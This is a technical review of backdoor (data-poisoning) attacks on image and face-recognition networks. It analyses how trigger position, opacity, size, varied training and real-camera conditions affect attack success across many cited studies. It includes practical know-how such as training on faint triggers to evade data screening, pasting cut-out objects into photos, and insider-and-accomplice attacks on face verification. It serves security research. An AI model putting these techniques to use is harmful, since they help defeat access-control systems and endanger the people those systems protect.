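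The 50% threshold is also a generous definition of robustness. A change that lowers the success rate from 89% to 55% would not cross it, although the attacker would fail 45% of the time instead of 11%. At a door where a few failed attempts bring a guard, the higher failure rate could make the attack not worth trying. But if the attacker can stay in front of the camera and keep adjusting the trigger, even a low success rate per picture may be enough.

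The digital tests also mostly changed one thing at a time. A person who holds the square too far away will probably also tilt and misplace it. Several small changes together could stop a trigger from working even if each one alone would not. The volunteers' photographs included some of these combined errors, but the red frame kept them small.

The most important limit, which Pasquini and Böhme acknowledge, is that they studied a few ready-made networks. The face results come from a single network with a single trigger, and the age network came from the same team and the same poisoning method. Nobody retrained the face network several times to see how much the results vary between runs. The 2,622 photographs make each success rate precise for this network, but they don't show how another network would behave.

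A trigger's sensitivity may depend heavily on the poisoning method. This trigger was tailored to one neuron in one network, and half the retraining pictures contained it. A glasses trigger planted with a few dozen photographs might be more or less sensitive to changes. Idiap's *Backdoored Face-Networks (BFN) dataset*, a later public collection from a Swiss research institute, would allow a broader test. It contains networks with different triggers, networks with different ways of placing them, and clean networks that could be used to measure the no-trigger rates.

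The network was also an identity classifier. An altered trigger that still gives the target identity the highest score in a classifier might be too weak to pass the match threshold of a system that compares faces.

Finally, the attack was not designed to tolerate changes to the trigger. The retraining pictures all had the same square in the same place, so the network was never trained to respond to a moved or tilted one. Pasquini and Böhme suggested studying attacks that vary the trigger during poisoning. Varying the opacity, at least, can make a backdoor much less sensitive to opacity changes. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (2025), a network trained on ordinary small photographs with a mixture of solid and faint triggers had an attack success rate of 92.77% at the least favourable opacity, compared with 10.61% for the best network trained on a single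 opacity.

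## Why small changes weaken a trigger, and when they do not

Moving a trigger by two or three pixels can greatly weaken a backdoor. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* showed this with CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. The researchers put a 3-by-3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the training images, the poisoned ones, and trained two common network designs, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. The attack success rate was 100% with the square in its usual place and below 50% when it was shifted by two or three pixels. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) published a shorter account of the same experiments in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* and argued that such attacks are far less effective in physical settings.

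That conclusion seems to conflict with *Trembling triggers*, where no invisible change could push the face trigger below 50%. Much of the difference is due to scale.

| | CIFAR-10 patch | Face trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the picture | 32 pixels | 224 pixels |
| Width of the trigger | 3 pixels | about 59 pixels |
| Sideways shift of 6–9% of the picture's width | 2–3 pixels | 14–21 pixels |
| Part of the trigger still on its old position after that shift | 33% to none | 76% to 64% |

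A shift of two or three pixels is small relative to the picture, but it moves the small patch almost completely off its old position. The face square would have to move 39 to 59 pixels to do the same. The two experiments also used different networks and poisoning methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of trigger size.

### Why the network cares about position

When a trigger is moved, its overlap with the old position should matter only if the network has learned that position. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole picture, so when the trigger moves, the filters' response moves with it. The effect on the network's answer depends on how the last layers use that response.

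Suppose the last filters produce a map of 4 by 4 cells, and the trigger gives one cell a value of 8 and leaves the others at 0. Many networks give each of the 16 cells its own weight in the final layer. If every poisoned image has the trigger in the bottom right corner, training may raise only that cell's weight, say to 1. The trigger then adds 8 to the target's score in that corner and nothing elsewhere. Other networks use global average pooling, which replaces the 16 cells with their average. The average is 0.5 wherever the trigger is, so a weight of 16 would add 8 to the score in every position.

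Koffas tested this idea on CIFAR-10 by training networks with and without global average pooling on 100 poisoned images, using a 64-pixel trigger. With or without pooling, the attack in most cases worked only when the trigger was in the same position in testing as in training. The main exception was a square trained in a corner and tested in the middle. In one network, pooling raised its success rate from less than 1% to 46% or 48%, depending on the corner. In ResNet18, where the version without pooling was unusually inaccurate, the rate rose from 3% to 25% for one corner and from 9% to 37% for the other.

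In *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) ran each test ten times. On images, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time only when the trigger was in the same position as in training. Global average pooling raised the success rate to about 33% in three of the cases where the positions differed, and poisoning many more images made little difference. In a large speech recognition network, however, pooling made a short high tone effective at the beginning, middle or end of a recording, regardless of where it had been in training.

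Koffas and colleagues suggest that pooling does little for images because the earlier layers of a deep network have already discarded spatial information. This explanation seems incomplete, because a network without that information would respond to the trigger anywhere in the image. The filters may also learn position. Koffas's main image network adds a border of zeros before filtering, so a filter applied near the corner covers both the trigger and the border and can learn the combination. Repeatedly halving the image's resolution could also make position matter, and may explain the 8-pixel peaks in the face tests.

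Tests on mirrored images provide further evidence that position matters. Mirroring moved the corner patch to the other side and cut its success rate from 100% to about 1%. It also reversed the pattern within the patch, so the move may not account for the whole drop. Mirroring did not affect Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, whose trigger is symmetrical and so stays the same.

Changes that left the trigger in place weakened the attack much less. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* describes tests that varied the colour of whole pictures or added random noise. In ResNet-34, the corner patch still had a success rate of 100% after every change in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation, and also with noise so strong that clean accuracy fell to 36.4%. The noise result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper does not report how often the network classified noisy pictures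 without the trigger as the target. The network got almost two-thirds of those pictures wrong, and a quarter of its training images had carried the target's label, so it may have classified many of them as the target even without the trigger.

The order of steps in training may have exaggerated the sensitivity to position. Developers commonly shift training pictures at random by a few pixels so that the network learns to tolerate such shifts. In these experiments, the researchers shifted the clean pictures first and then added the trigger, so it was in the same place every time. If an attacker could only supply poisoned pictures, the developer's software would shift each picture with the trigger already in it, and the network would see the trigger in many positions.

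### Varying the trigger in training

Li and colleagues tested the effect of varying the trigger. They mirrored poisoned images at random, shrank them by up to 4 pixels and placed each one at a random position in a black frame 32 pixels wide. They did the same to the clean training images, because otherwise the network might have learned the black border as another trigger.

The table gives attack success rates for VGG-19. The tests also placed each shrunken picture at random in a black frame.

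| Attack | Trigger in training | Unchanged picture | Mirrored | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid patch | Fixed | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Solid patch | Varied | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint patch | Fixed | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Faint patch | Varied | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Clean-label attack | Fixed | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
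| Clean-label attack | Varied | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

The random placement helps explain the results for fixed triggers. A picture shrunk to 30 pixels fits into the frame in nine positions, one of which leaves the patch in its corner. If all nine are equally likely, the patch is in place 11% of the time, not far below the solid patch's success rate of 14.9% in ResNet-34 and 22.7% in VGG-19. A picture shrunk to 28 pixels fits in 25 positions, so the patch would be in place 4% of the time. The success rate was less than 2%, which suggests that the shrinking itself also weakened the trigger.

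Varying the trigger left both poison-label attacks almost unaffected by these changes. The clean-label attack became more tolerant too, but its success on unchanged pictures fell by almost 10 percentage points. It used far fewer poisoned images than the other two attacks (a quarter of one class out of ten, or 2.5% of the training set), and a network needs more examples to learn a varied trigger.

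The tolerance did not extend far beyond the positions and sizes used in training. The researchers had shrunk training images by at most 4 pixels, and the attack succeeded far less often when they shrank test images by more than that. In networks trained on a narrower range, the attack also failed at 4 pixels.

Saliency maps show the pixels that most affect a network's answer. They suggest that when the researchers altered a picture containing a trigger, the network trained on a fixed trigger relied mainly on the outline of the object, while the network trained on a varied trigger still relied on the patch. In a small test with printed pictures and a camera, only the network trained on a varied trigger gave the target answer. The test used too few photographs to establish a success rate, but its result fits the digital tests.

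### Triggers that are stronger or weaker than in training

A trigger can also become fainter, more opaque, smaller or larger without moving. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* covers these changes in much more detail than earlier work. For each kind of trigger, the researchers chose a series of strengths, usually nine, trained a separate network at each one and tested each network at every strength. They did this for 13 trigger configurations on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and CelebA. The CelebA pictures show faces, but the networks sorted them into eight groups by smile, open mouth and heavy makeup rather than identifying people.

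The table shows some results for a square patch on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned. As before, a rate of about 10% means failure.

| Opacity in training | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.3 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 0.7 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.29% | 16.88% | 21.55% | 23.86% | 25.89% |
| 0.3 | 88.95% | 98.72% | 99.98% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 42.71% | 92.35% | 99.88% | 100% | 100% |
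| 0.7 | 10.56% | 20.78% | 98.66% | 99.98% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 9.90% | 10.25% | 46.49% | 97.01% | 99.98% |

Once the network had learned a trigger, a more solid version worked at least as well. A fainter version worked only down to a point, and that point depended on the opacity used in training. For training opacities from 0.5 to 1.0, success passed 50% when the test opacity was roughly half the training opacity. (Drawing straight lines between the published values puts it between 43% and 52%.)

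This is roughly what we would expect given how classifiers learn. In training, the network has to separate pictures with the full trigger from pictures without it, and a boundary halfway between the two groups leaves the most room for error on both sides. A trigger at 60% of its training opacity then falls on the target's side of the boundary, one at 40% falls on the other side, and an extra-strong one falls well within the target's side. Measurements inside the networks are consistent with this explanation, because the neurons involved in the backdoor responded more strongly as the trigger became more opaque.

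The grey patch in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* behaved similarly. Darkening its grey pixels, which brought them closer to the black ones, sharply reduced the success rate, but lightening them had no effect.

Tolerance also varies between network designs. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training images with a solid patch, then tested the patch at an opacity of 0.2. Its success rate was 10.96% on ResNet-18 and 70.24% on SimpleViT, a much larger network that processes the picture as a set of tiles.

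### Why an exact match is not always best

In the CIFAR-10 results, a faint trigger worked better when the network had been trained on a slightly stronger one than on an equally faint one. At a test opacity of 0.2, training at 0.2 gave a success rate of 13.29%, and training at 0.3 gave 88.95%. The trigger at 0.2 was too weak for the network to learn properly. At 0.3 the network could learn it, and the boundary it learned was low enough to include most pictures at 0.2.

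Mixing opacities extended the range further. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training images, giving half of these a faint trigger with an opacity of 0.1 and the other half a stronger one. They then looked at the opacity at which each network did worst.

| Opacities in training | Lowest success rate | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best single opacity | 10.61% | 84.67% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 89.29% | 98.76% |
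| 0.5 and 0.1 | 79.31% | 97.47% |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 92.77% | 99.08% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 66.98% | 92.83% |

In the abstract, the 92.77% figure is for a mixture of opacities 1.0 and 0.1, but in the detailed results it is for 0.7 and 0.1. The strong trigger probably helps the network find the pattern, and the faint one then extends the response to opacities that the network couldn't have learned alone. The lowest rates vary irregularly as the stronger opacity increases, so the ranking of the mixtures may be partly chance, but all the mixtures did far better than the best single opacity.

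Using a fainter trigger in training than in testing can also help an attacker avoid detection. One method of screening training data caught 98.6% of the poisoned images when the patch had an opacity of 0.9, but only 12.8% at 0.4. With the fainter patch in training and a solid one in testing, the attack still succeeded 96.54% of the time. Chen and colleagues had used the same approach in 2017, training on faint glasses and testing with solid ones. However, the fainter triggers were easier to reconstruct with methods that inspect the finished network for a backdoor.

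### Larger triggers are not always stronger

Changing a trigger's size had less predictable effects than changing its opacity. The researchers varied the width of a patch showing a bomb on the 128-pixel-wide CelebA pictures. The success rate of failed attacks there levelled off at about 28%, presumably because the target group was large.

| Width in training | Tested at 8 pixels | Tested at 12 pixels | Tested at 16 pixels | Tested at 20 pixels | Tested at 24 pixels |
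|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 99.79% | 99.74% | 99.30% | 72.69% | 34.11% |
| 14 pixels | 81.64% | 99.86% | 99.93% | 99.79% | 97.28% |
| 24 pixels | 27.92% | 28.60% | 63.05% | 99.32% | 99.95% |

A patch shown much smaller than in training failed to trigger the backdoor, as a faint one would. But the smallest training patch also failed when tripled in width. Enlarging a patch spreads out its details, so a network that learned the small version may no longer recognise them. The researchers attribute such failures to a lack of overlap between the training and test sizes.

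They supported this with two other shapes. A white ring that was 8 pixels wide in training succeeded 33.35% of the time when tested at 12 pixels. A fan-shaped flower, which covers much of the same area at both sizes, succeeded 99.93% of the time. The flower's success rate fell to 50.59% at 16 pixels.

This helps explain why the trigger in the face tests succeeded less often when it was enlarged but more often when it was made more opaque. Making the trigger more opaque strengthens the pattern the network learned, while enlarging it also changes that pattern. The medium patch was the most tolerant of the three in the table, probably because its size was never very far from the size in the test.

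### How far a trigger can stray

Feng and colleagues describe the limit geometrically. A network uses a picture's features to score each possible answer. Pictures with the training trigger form a cluster in feature space, and pictures with a changed trigger form another, which may be nearby or far away.

The condition for a changed trigger to keep working uses four quantities:

- γ is the margin, the target's score at the centre of the training trigger's cluster minus the highest other score there.
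- L is the most that any score can change when the features move by one unit near that centre.
- a is the distance between the centres of the two clusters.
- r is the radius around the changed trigger's centre that contains a chosen share of its pictures, such as 95%.

The sum a + r is the reach, the greatest possible distance between the training trigger's centre and any picture within that radius. The attack success rate of the changed trigger is at least the chosen share if:

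a + r < γ / (2L)

The factor of 2 is there because moving away from the centre can lower the target's score and raise a rival's at the same time. Over a distance d, each score can change by at most L · d, so the gap between them can shrink by at most 2L · d. The target keeps the higher score as long as 2L · d is less than the margin.

A hypothetical network has a margin of 12 and an L of 1.5, so the limit is 12 / (2 × 1.5) = 4. The attack success rate with the training trigger is 99%. The table shows four altered versions of the trigger, with radii that contain 95% of the pictures.

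| Change to the trigger | Distance between centres | Radius | Reach | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight tilt | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | at least 95% | 97% |
| Slight shift | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.9 | at least 95% | 96% |
| Smaller size | 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 | none | 80% |
| Large shift | 6.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | none | 7% |

The smaller trigger exceeds the limit but still works most of the time. The condition guarantees success within the limit but does not imply failure beyond it, because it assumes that the features always move in the worst possible direction. A more opaque trigger can move the features far from the centre but deeper into the region classified as the target, which would explain why triggers trained at an opacity of 0.3 worked perfectly at 1.0.

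The condition also shows that how alike two triggers look to a person is a poor guide to how close their clusters are. Its weakness is that L is hard to measure for a real network. Feng and colleagues use the condition to interpret their results but don't estimate L, so their experiments support the general idea without testing the inequality.

### The trigger generalization gap

What the experiments do measure is the trigger generalization gap, the success lost when the trigger changes:

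gap = max(0, A − F)

A is the attack success rate with the training trigger, and F is the average success rate over a set of altered triggers not used in training. In the invented example, the four altered triggers average 70%, so the gap is 99 − 70 = 29 percentage points. Two of them work almost as well as the original, and one is useless. Because an average can hide such differences, Feng and colleagues also report how much success varies between altered triggers.

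For faint patterns, the gap was at most 5.4 points across 75 combinations of five image collections, five network designs and three poisoning rates. The largest gap occurred with ResNet-18 on photographs of house numbers with 0.5% of the training images poisoned, where the attack's success rate fell from 95.6% to 90.2%. With 1% poisoned, no gap exceeded 3.5 points.

These small gaps don't mean that a backdoor will survive any small accidental change, because the attacker designed the training trigger for this purpose and chose changed versions whose features stayed close to it. Another experiment, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, shows how much that choice mattered. The training trigger had a success rate of 99.5%.

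| Changed triggers | Average success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by a trained generator | 97.1% | 2.4 points |
| Random, kept only if their features stayed close | 93.5% | 6.0 points |
| Evenly spread within set bounds | 91.4% | 8.1 points |
| Random within the permitted family | 75.0% | 24.5 points |
| Outside the permitted family | 10.1% | 89.4 points |

Random changes from the same family reduced the backdoor's success about ten times as much as chosen ones did, and changes outside that family destroyed the backdoor. Selecting for nearby features clearly helped, but the good result for evenly spread changes suggests that keeping changes within bounds may matter a lot too. The random cases are more relevant for an attacker in front of a camera, because distance, angle and lighting change the trigger regardless of the network's features.

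The gap measures how a network responds to altered triggers that were not in its training data. This also makes it different from the tolerance that Li and colleagues achieved by varying the trigger, since their networks were trained on mirrored and shrunken triggers. A patch whose success rate falls from 100% to 1.1% when mirrored has a gap of 98.9 points.

### Do these results apply to faces?

Among these studies, only *Trembling triggers* tested altered triggers on a network that identifies people. The experiments with shifted and varied patches and with global average pooling used CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles. Feng and colleagues included ImageNet-1K, which has ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories, so the small gaps they found are not confined to tiny pictures, but they did not test on faces. The tests on faces covered many more kinds of change, but the network was trained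 with one fixed trigger. None of these papers tested whether varied training would make a face trigger as tolerant as the CIFAR-10 patch.

The condition for a trigger to work is also different in networks that compare faces, because a match depends on the angle between two embeddings. In an all-to-one backdoor, the angle between two triggered embeddings is at most the sum of their angles from the trigger's centre. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.5 allows up to 60° between matching embeddings. If the embedding of the insider's enrolment photo is 10° from the centre, an accomplice whose trigger looks different at the gate is certain to match if their embedding is within 50° of the centre. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces that limit to about 36°.

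A stricter threshold therefore leaves a smaller margin for a badly placed or faded trigger. The margin an attacker needs depends on how many degrees a given shift, tilt or change of size adds, and none of these experiments measured that.

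## Triggers in front of a real camera

An attacker in front of a camera chooses which object to wear or hold, but the room, the lens and the recognition software determine how that object appears in the network's input.

Cropping and straightening the face undo some of the camera's effects. If someone stands twice as far away, their face is half as wide in the picture, and the software enlarges it again. Sunglasses shrink and grow with the face, so their relative size stays the same. But the relative size of a card held out toward the camera changes with distance. If the face is 50 centimetres from the lens and the card is 10 centimetres in front of the face, the card looks 25% larger than it would beside the face. When the face is two metres away, the same 10-centimetre gap makes the card look only about 5% larger.

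If a face crop is 28 pixels wide in the original picture, a sticker one-tenth as wide spans only about 3 pixels, and the software can't restore the lost detail by enlarging the crop to 112 pixels. The software can level a tilted head, but it can't turn a profile to face the camera. A flat trigger turned sideways by an angle θ therefore appears at cos θ of its width, which is 87% at 30° and 50% at 60°.

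Dim light darkens both the trigger and the skin, which reduces the contrast between them. A camera can correct the overall exposure, but not a shadow across half the trigger. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, which erases fine patterns and leaves broad shapes. Sensor noise and file compression add more errors, and the wearer may bend the trigger or cover part of it with their fingers.

### Seven objects and ten volunteers

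Chen and colleagues tested real glasses on five friends. Wenger and colleagues ran a much larger trial for *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, which they released in 2020 and published in 2021. They used a phone to photograph ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with each of seven trigger objects and with none. The collection has 3,205 photographs, 535 of them without a trigger.

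For each object, the researchers retrained the last two layers of three face networks to recognise the ten volunteers. A quarter of the training photographs showed people wearing the object, all labelled as one target volunteer. They repeated this with each volunteer as the target and averaged the results. The table gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
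|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

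Networks without a backdoor scored about 10% on the same measure, as expected when one photograph in ten shows the target. Every object except the earrings therefore worked very well as a trigger. But some of them lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. The clean networks identified 99–100% of these correctly, and a customer might well notice a fall to 90%.

The attack also needed many poisoned photographs. A poisoning rate of 25% meant adding about 143 of them to roughly 428 ordinary training photographs. The target had only about 43 genuine photographs, so more than three-quarters of the pictures labeled with the target's name showed somebody wearing the trigger.

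Wenger and colleagues then tested a weaker attacker, who could poison photographs of only 10 of the 75 people in the training data. The other 65 were public figures, and one of them was the target. Sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time, the filled-in tattoo 99%, the bandana 98% and the outline tattoo 97%. The dots fell to 85% and the white tape to 68%. With up to 500 people in the training data, sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%, although the researchers retrained five layers in that test instead of two.

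### Blur, compression and noise

To imitate a poor camera, the researchers blurred the test photographs, compressed them or added random noise, in steps from mild to severe. They did not alter the training photographs. The sunglasses and the bandana, the two larger objects, kept working as triggers even when the damage had visibly reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary faces. For some of the smaller objects, attack success fell along with that accuracy.

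A security system therefore can't rely on poor image quality to disable a large trigger, because ordinary recognition may fail first. This agrees with *Trembling triggers*, where saving the picture as a JPEG hardly weakened the attack. But these tests damaged photographs that were otherwise like the training ones, without changing the angle, distance or light.

### Training on pasted objects

Photographing many people in the same sunglasses takes time and may attract attention. Wenger and colleagues therefore tested whether an attacker could paste the object into existing photographs instead. They photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out and added them to ordinary pictures. Networks trained on these pictures responded to the real objects about as often as to the pasted ones.

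Chen and colleagues found in 2017 that pasted glasses alone were not enough. Their experiment differed from that of Wenger and colleagues in ways that could explain the different results. Chen and colleagues added at most a few hundred poisoned pictures to a training set of 600,000, whereas Wenger and colleagues poisoned up to 40% of a small training set. Chen and colleagues also tested wearers their network had never seen, while Wenger and colleagues tested the volunteers their network had been trained to recognise.

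That second difference affects all the results for the seven objects. The researchers randomly split each object's photographs between training and testing, so a test photograph of a volunteer in the bandana could closely resemble a training photograph of the same volunteer in the same bandana and room. The network might have learned something about those particular pictures as well as about the bandana.

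A small video test partly addresses this problem. The researchers filmed participants wearing the bandana in a new setting, with a different phone, and extracted the faces automatically. The attack succeeded 95% of the time, but the test included no new people or bandanas.

### When the camera conditions get worse

In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) criticised an early version of Wenger and colleagues' study on the same grounds. The attackers had faced the camera from a suitable distance, and the test photographs closely resembled the poisoned ones.

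The paper's own experiment used a VGG-Face network trained on about 10,000 photographs of 100 people, including 50 poisoned photographs. The attacker wore a black square 6 centimetres wide, a black triangle or black-framed glasses. One set of test photographs was taken in simple conditions and another with a mixture of difficult angles, distances and lighting.

They also trained a second version of each network on varied triggers. Before each pass through the data, the software altered about half of the poisoned photographs by changing their size, angle or brightness or by adding noise. The table shows average success over five targets.

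| Trigger | Ordinary training, simple conditions | Ordinary training, difficult conditions | Varied training, simple conditions | Varied training, difficult conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on the forehead | 91% | 5% | 99% | 78% |
| Square on the chin | 87% | 10% | 97% | 75% |
| Triangle | 96% | 11% | 97% | 82% |
| Glasses | 96% | 9% | 100% | 79% |

Each result comes from only 20 photographs, so one photograph changes it by 5 percentage points. Varied training had a far larger effect. In difficult conditions, the best single result with ordinary training was 35%, and the worst with varied training was 60%.

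In a test on one target, Xue and colleagues found that 50 poisoned photographs gave a 90% success rate in difficult conditions with varied training and 15% without it. Without varied training, the rate stayed low even when they added more photographs. This is the best evidence so far that the varied training Li and colleagues had tested on small pictures of animals and vehicles also helps with faces. However, the method changes the poisoned photographs in every training pass, so the attacker needs access to the training process. An attacker who can only supply photographs would have to vary them beforehand.

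Wenger and colleagues' training software also rotated photographs by up to 30° and shifted them by up to 10% of their width to make up for a small dataset. This probably made their triggers more tolerant too. The difficult conditions in Xue and colleagues' test combined several changes, so the results don't show which change weakened the triggers most.

More recent research on varied triggers has mostly moved to object detection, in which a network finds and names the things in a scene. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as the trigger and trains the network on pictures of it from several viewpoints, at different sizes and in different places. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial relationship between objects as its trigger. Its success rate was close to 100% in four videos with varied conditions and about 5% lower in two with more extreme angles and longer distances. These results suggest that a trigger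 can work from a wide range of camera positions, but neither attack had to work on software that crops and compares faces.

### Why the earrings failed

Earrings were the only trigger that clearly failed in Wenger and colleagues' trial. Raising the poisoning rate to 40% brought the earrings' attack success rate on VGG16 to only 80%, while clean accuracy fell to 75%. Their small size was probably not the reason, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well.

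The researchers examined the networks with class activation maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influence a network's output. For the network trained with earrings as the trigger, the maps highlighted mainly the facial features, whether or not the person was wearing the earrings. The maps for other networks, with and without backdoors, were similar.

They then digitally pasted an earring at different positions and trained new networks for each position. Attack success fell as the earring moved away from the centre of the face. Hair or a turned head can hide a real earring, but neither would explain this result because the earring was added digitally. Finally, they moved the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck and the earring to the middle of the face. The table again gives attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets.

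| Network | Object | On the face | Off the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Earrings | 99% (100%) | 69% (91%) |
| VGG16 | Bandana | 98% (100%) | 72% (93%) |
| VGG16 | Sunglasses | 99% (100%) | 81% (90%) |
| ResNet50 | Earrings | 98% (85%) | 58% (88%) |
| ResNet50 | Bandana | 99% (100%) | 88% (66%) |
| ResNet50 | Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 73% (78%) |
| DenseNet | Earrings | 100% (93%) | 86% (63%) |
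| DenseNet | Bandana | 98% (94%) | 95% (64%) |
| DenseNet | Sunglasses | 95% (98%) | 100% (82%) |

On DenseNet, the sunglasses seem to work better off the face, and the bandana nearly as well as on it. But the network made many more mistakes on ordinary photographs. Wenger and colleagues found that when the network makes such mistakes, it tends to identify the person as the target, presumably because it couldn't use the earrings and learned to associate some of the poisoned people's facial features with the target instead.

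This raises the no-trigger rate. If all the mistakes went to the target, DenseNet with the off-face bandana would label 46% of ordinary photographs as the target (the 10% that show the target and the 36% it gets wrong). The bandana would have added only 49 percentage points, compared with 82 on the face. For the sunglasses, the same calculation gives 72 points off the face and 83 on it. Triggers therefore probably work better on the face for all three networks, though the advantage is smaller for some objects than for others.

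In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) found that earrings were a weak trigger in a different kind of attack. They faintly altered photographs of the target so that the network's features for those photographs resembled its features for one particular person wearing the trigger. The labels stayed correct, and the trigger never appeared in the training data. They used 21,238 photographs of ten new volunteers.

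For two pairs of attacker and target, the strongest version of the attack had these success rates:

| Object | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Face mask | 93.7% | 58.5% |
| Fake beard | 71.1% | 97.8% |
| Hat | 62.8% | 19.7% |
| Sunglasses | 46.6% | 25.3% |
| Earrings | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Headband | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Sticker | 0.0% | 65.1% |

The earrings and the headband, at the edge of the face, failed for both pairs. But the sticker failed completely for one pair and succeeded 65.1% of the time for the other, so position only partly explains the results. Dao and colleagues suggest that a trigger works best if it hides features the network needs to recognise the attacker, or resembles something the target often wears. In one comparison, two attackers with the same target wore the trigger, and a clean network was much less confident about the identity of one than the other. The backdoor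 succeeded 99.0% of the time for the attacker with the lower confidence and 86.8% for the other.

### On the face or beside it

When Pasquini and Böhme moved their square toward the centre of the picture, its success rate rose, which fits Wenger and colleagues' finding. The square had its highest success rate on faces it did not touch, but this is no evidence that a position off the face helps. Those faces were mostly small, and the backdoored network often classified them as the target even without the square. Allowing for that, the square raised the success rate less on those faces than on others.

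The square's success beside the face is still surprising. It worked on at least 89% of the faces it didn't touch, while a bandana moved to the neck worked 72% of the time on VGG16, a closely related network.

A likely reason is how Liu and colleagues made the square. They tailored it to one neuron, so the network was already sensitive to that pattern in that place before retraining. An ordinary bandana isn't tailored to the network in this way. But nobody has compared an optimised pattern with an ordinary one of the same size both on and off the face.

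Both teams retrained only the last layers, so that alone can't explain the difference. But it may explain why ordinary objects work poorly as triggers when they are off the face. The earlier layers had learned from clean photographs to concentrate on facial features, so they may pass on too little information about an ear or a neck for the later layers to learn a trigger there.

The feature extractors that Le Roux and colleagues poisoned support this explanation. The trigger was a square of random noise in the corner of the image, where it would mostly cover the neck or the background. The researchers had not optimised it for any network, yet it worked every time in digital tests. They apparently retrained the extractors without freezing any layers, so the earlier layers could adapt to the trigger. The rule that a trigger must be on the face probably applies mainly to ordinary objects and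 to attackers who can influence only the last layers.

A trigger worn on the face is also more practical in front of a camera than one held beside the head. Software that crops tightly may cut off part of a held object, and a worn object is much easier to keep in the right place.

### Objects that resemble the trigger

A network that tolerates changes in a trigger may also respond to other objects. Wenger and colleagues photographed people wearing 26 everyday accessories other than the trigger, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. Hats and headbands were among those that activated it most often.

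The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it about 20% of the time on average, and 14 of 15 other pairs of sunglasses never did. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, which taught the network that glasses alone don't indicate the target. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

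Chen and colleagues' finding that the wrong glasses never activated the backdoor may therefore depend on who was in their training data. A dataset of more than a thousand people would normally include many who wear glasses. An attacker can imitate such a dataset by adding correctly labelled photographs of people wearing objects similar to the trigger. In Wenger and colleagues' test, adding photographs of people in five other bandanas greatly reduced the false activations but did not eliminate them.

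Dao and colleagues measured the same problem in their one-to-one attack. Objects resembling the fake beard activated the backdoor 50.8% of the time when the attacker wore them, compared with 0.7% for objects resembling the sunglasses. The network misidentified other people wearing the real trigger as the target 12.5% of the time with the beard and 13.9% with the sunglasses. Adding a term to the attack's objective reduced these misidentification rates to 3.9% and 2.5%.

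### A sticky note in a complete system

The camera trials on faces described above all used identity classifiers. Le Roux and colleagues tested a physical trigger on a system that compares faces, using a face detector, a liveness detector and a backdoored extractor. They measured the survival rate, which is the attack success rate over the whole system, where any component can stop the image.

The trigger was a beige sticky note. The researchers took 20 photographs of it, held in a hand at different angles, and pasted the cut-out notes into training faces with random changes. The backdoor was all-to-one, so any two people holding the note should match. In digital tests the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time, and the extractor was about as accurate as the others on ordinary faces.

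Ten people then held a real note in front of a webcam. The researchers collected their pictures nine times over two days, which gave them more than 50 pairs of faces per day. The survival rate was about 70% when both pictures came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days.

Le Roux and colleagues blame changed conditions such as the lighting. An all-to-one backdoor may be especially sensitive to such changes because of its design. If both people pose in the same yellowish light, their embeddings may shift in a similar way and stay close together, even if neither is close to the training trigger. If they pose on different days, the shifts differ and the embeddings move apart.

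The lower figure is more relevant to most real attacks, because an insider normally enrols well before an accomplice uses the enrolment, often in another room and with another camera. The two-day trial did not test a change of camera.

The way people held or altered the note also mattered. The attack failed when:

- a hand hid two or more sides of the note
- someone crossed the note out with a pen
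- someone drew over two or more of its sides
- someone drew a large circle on it
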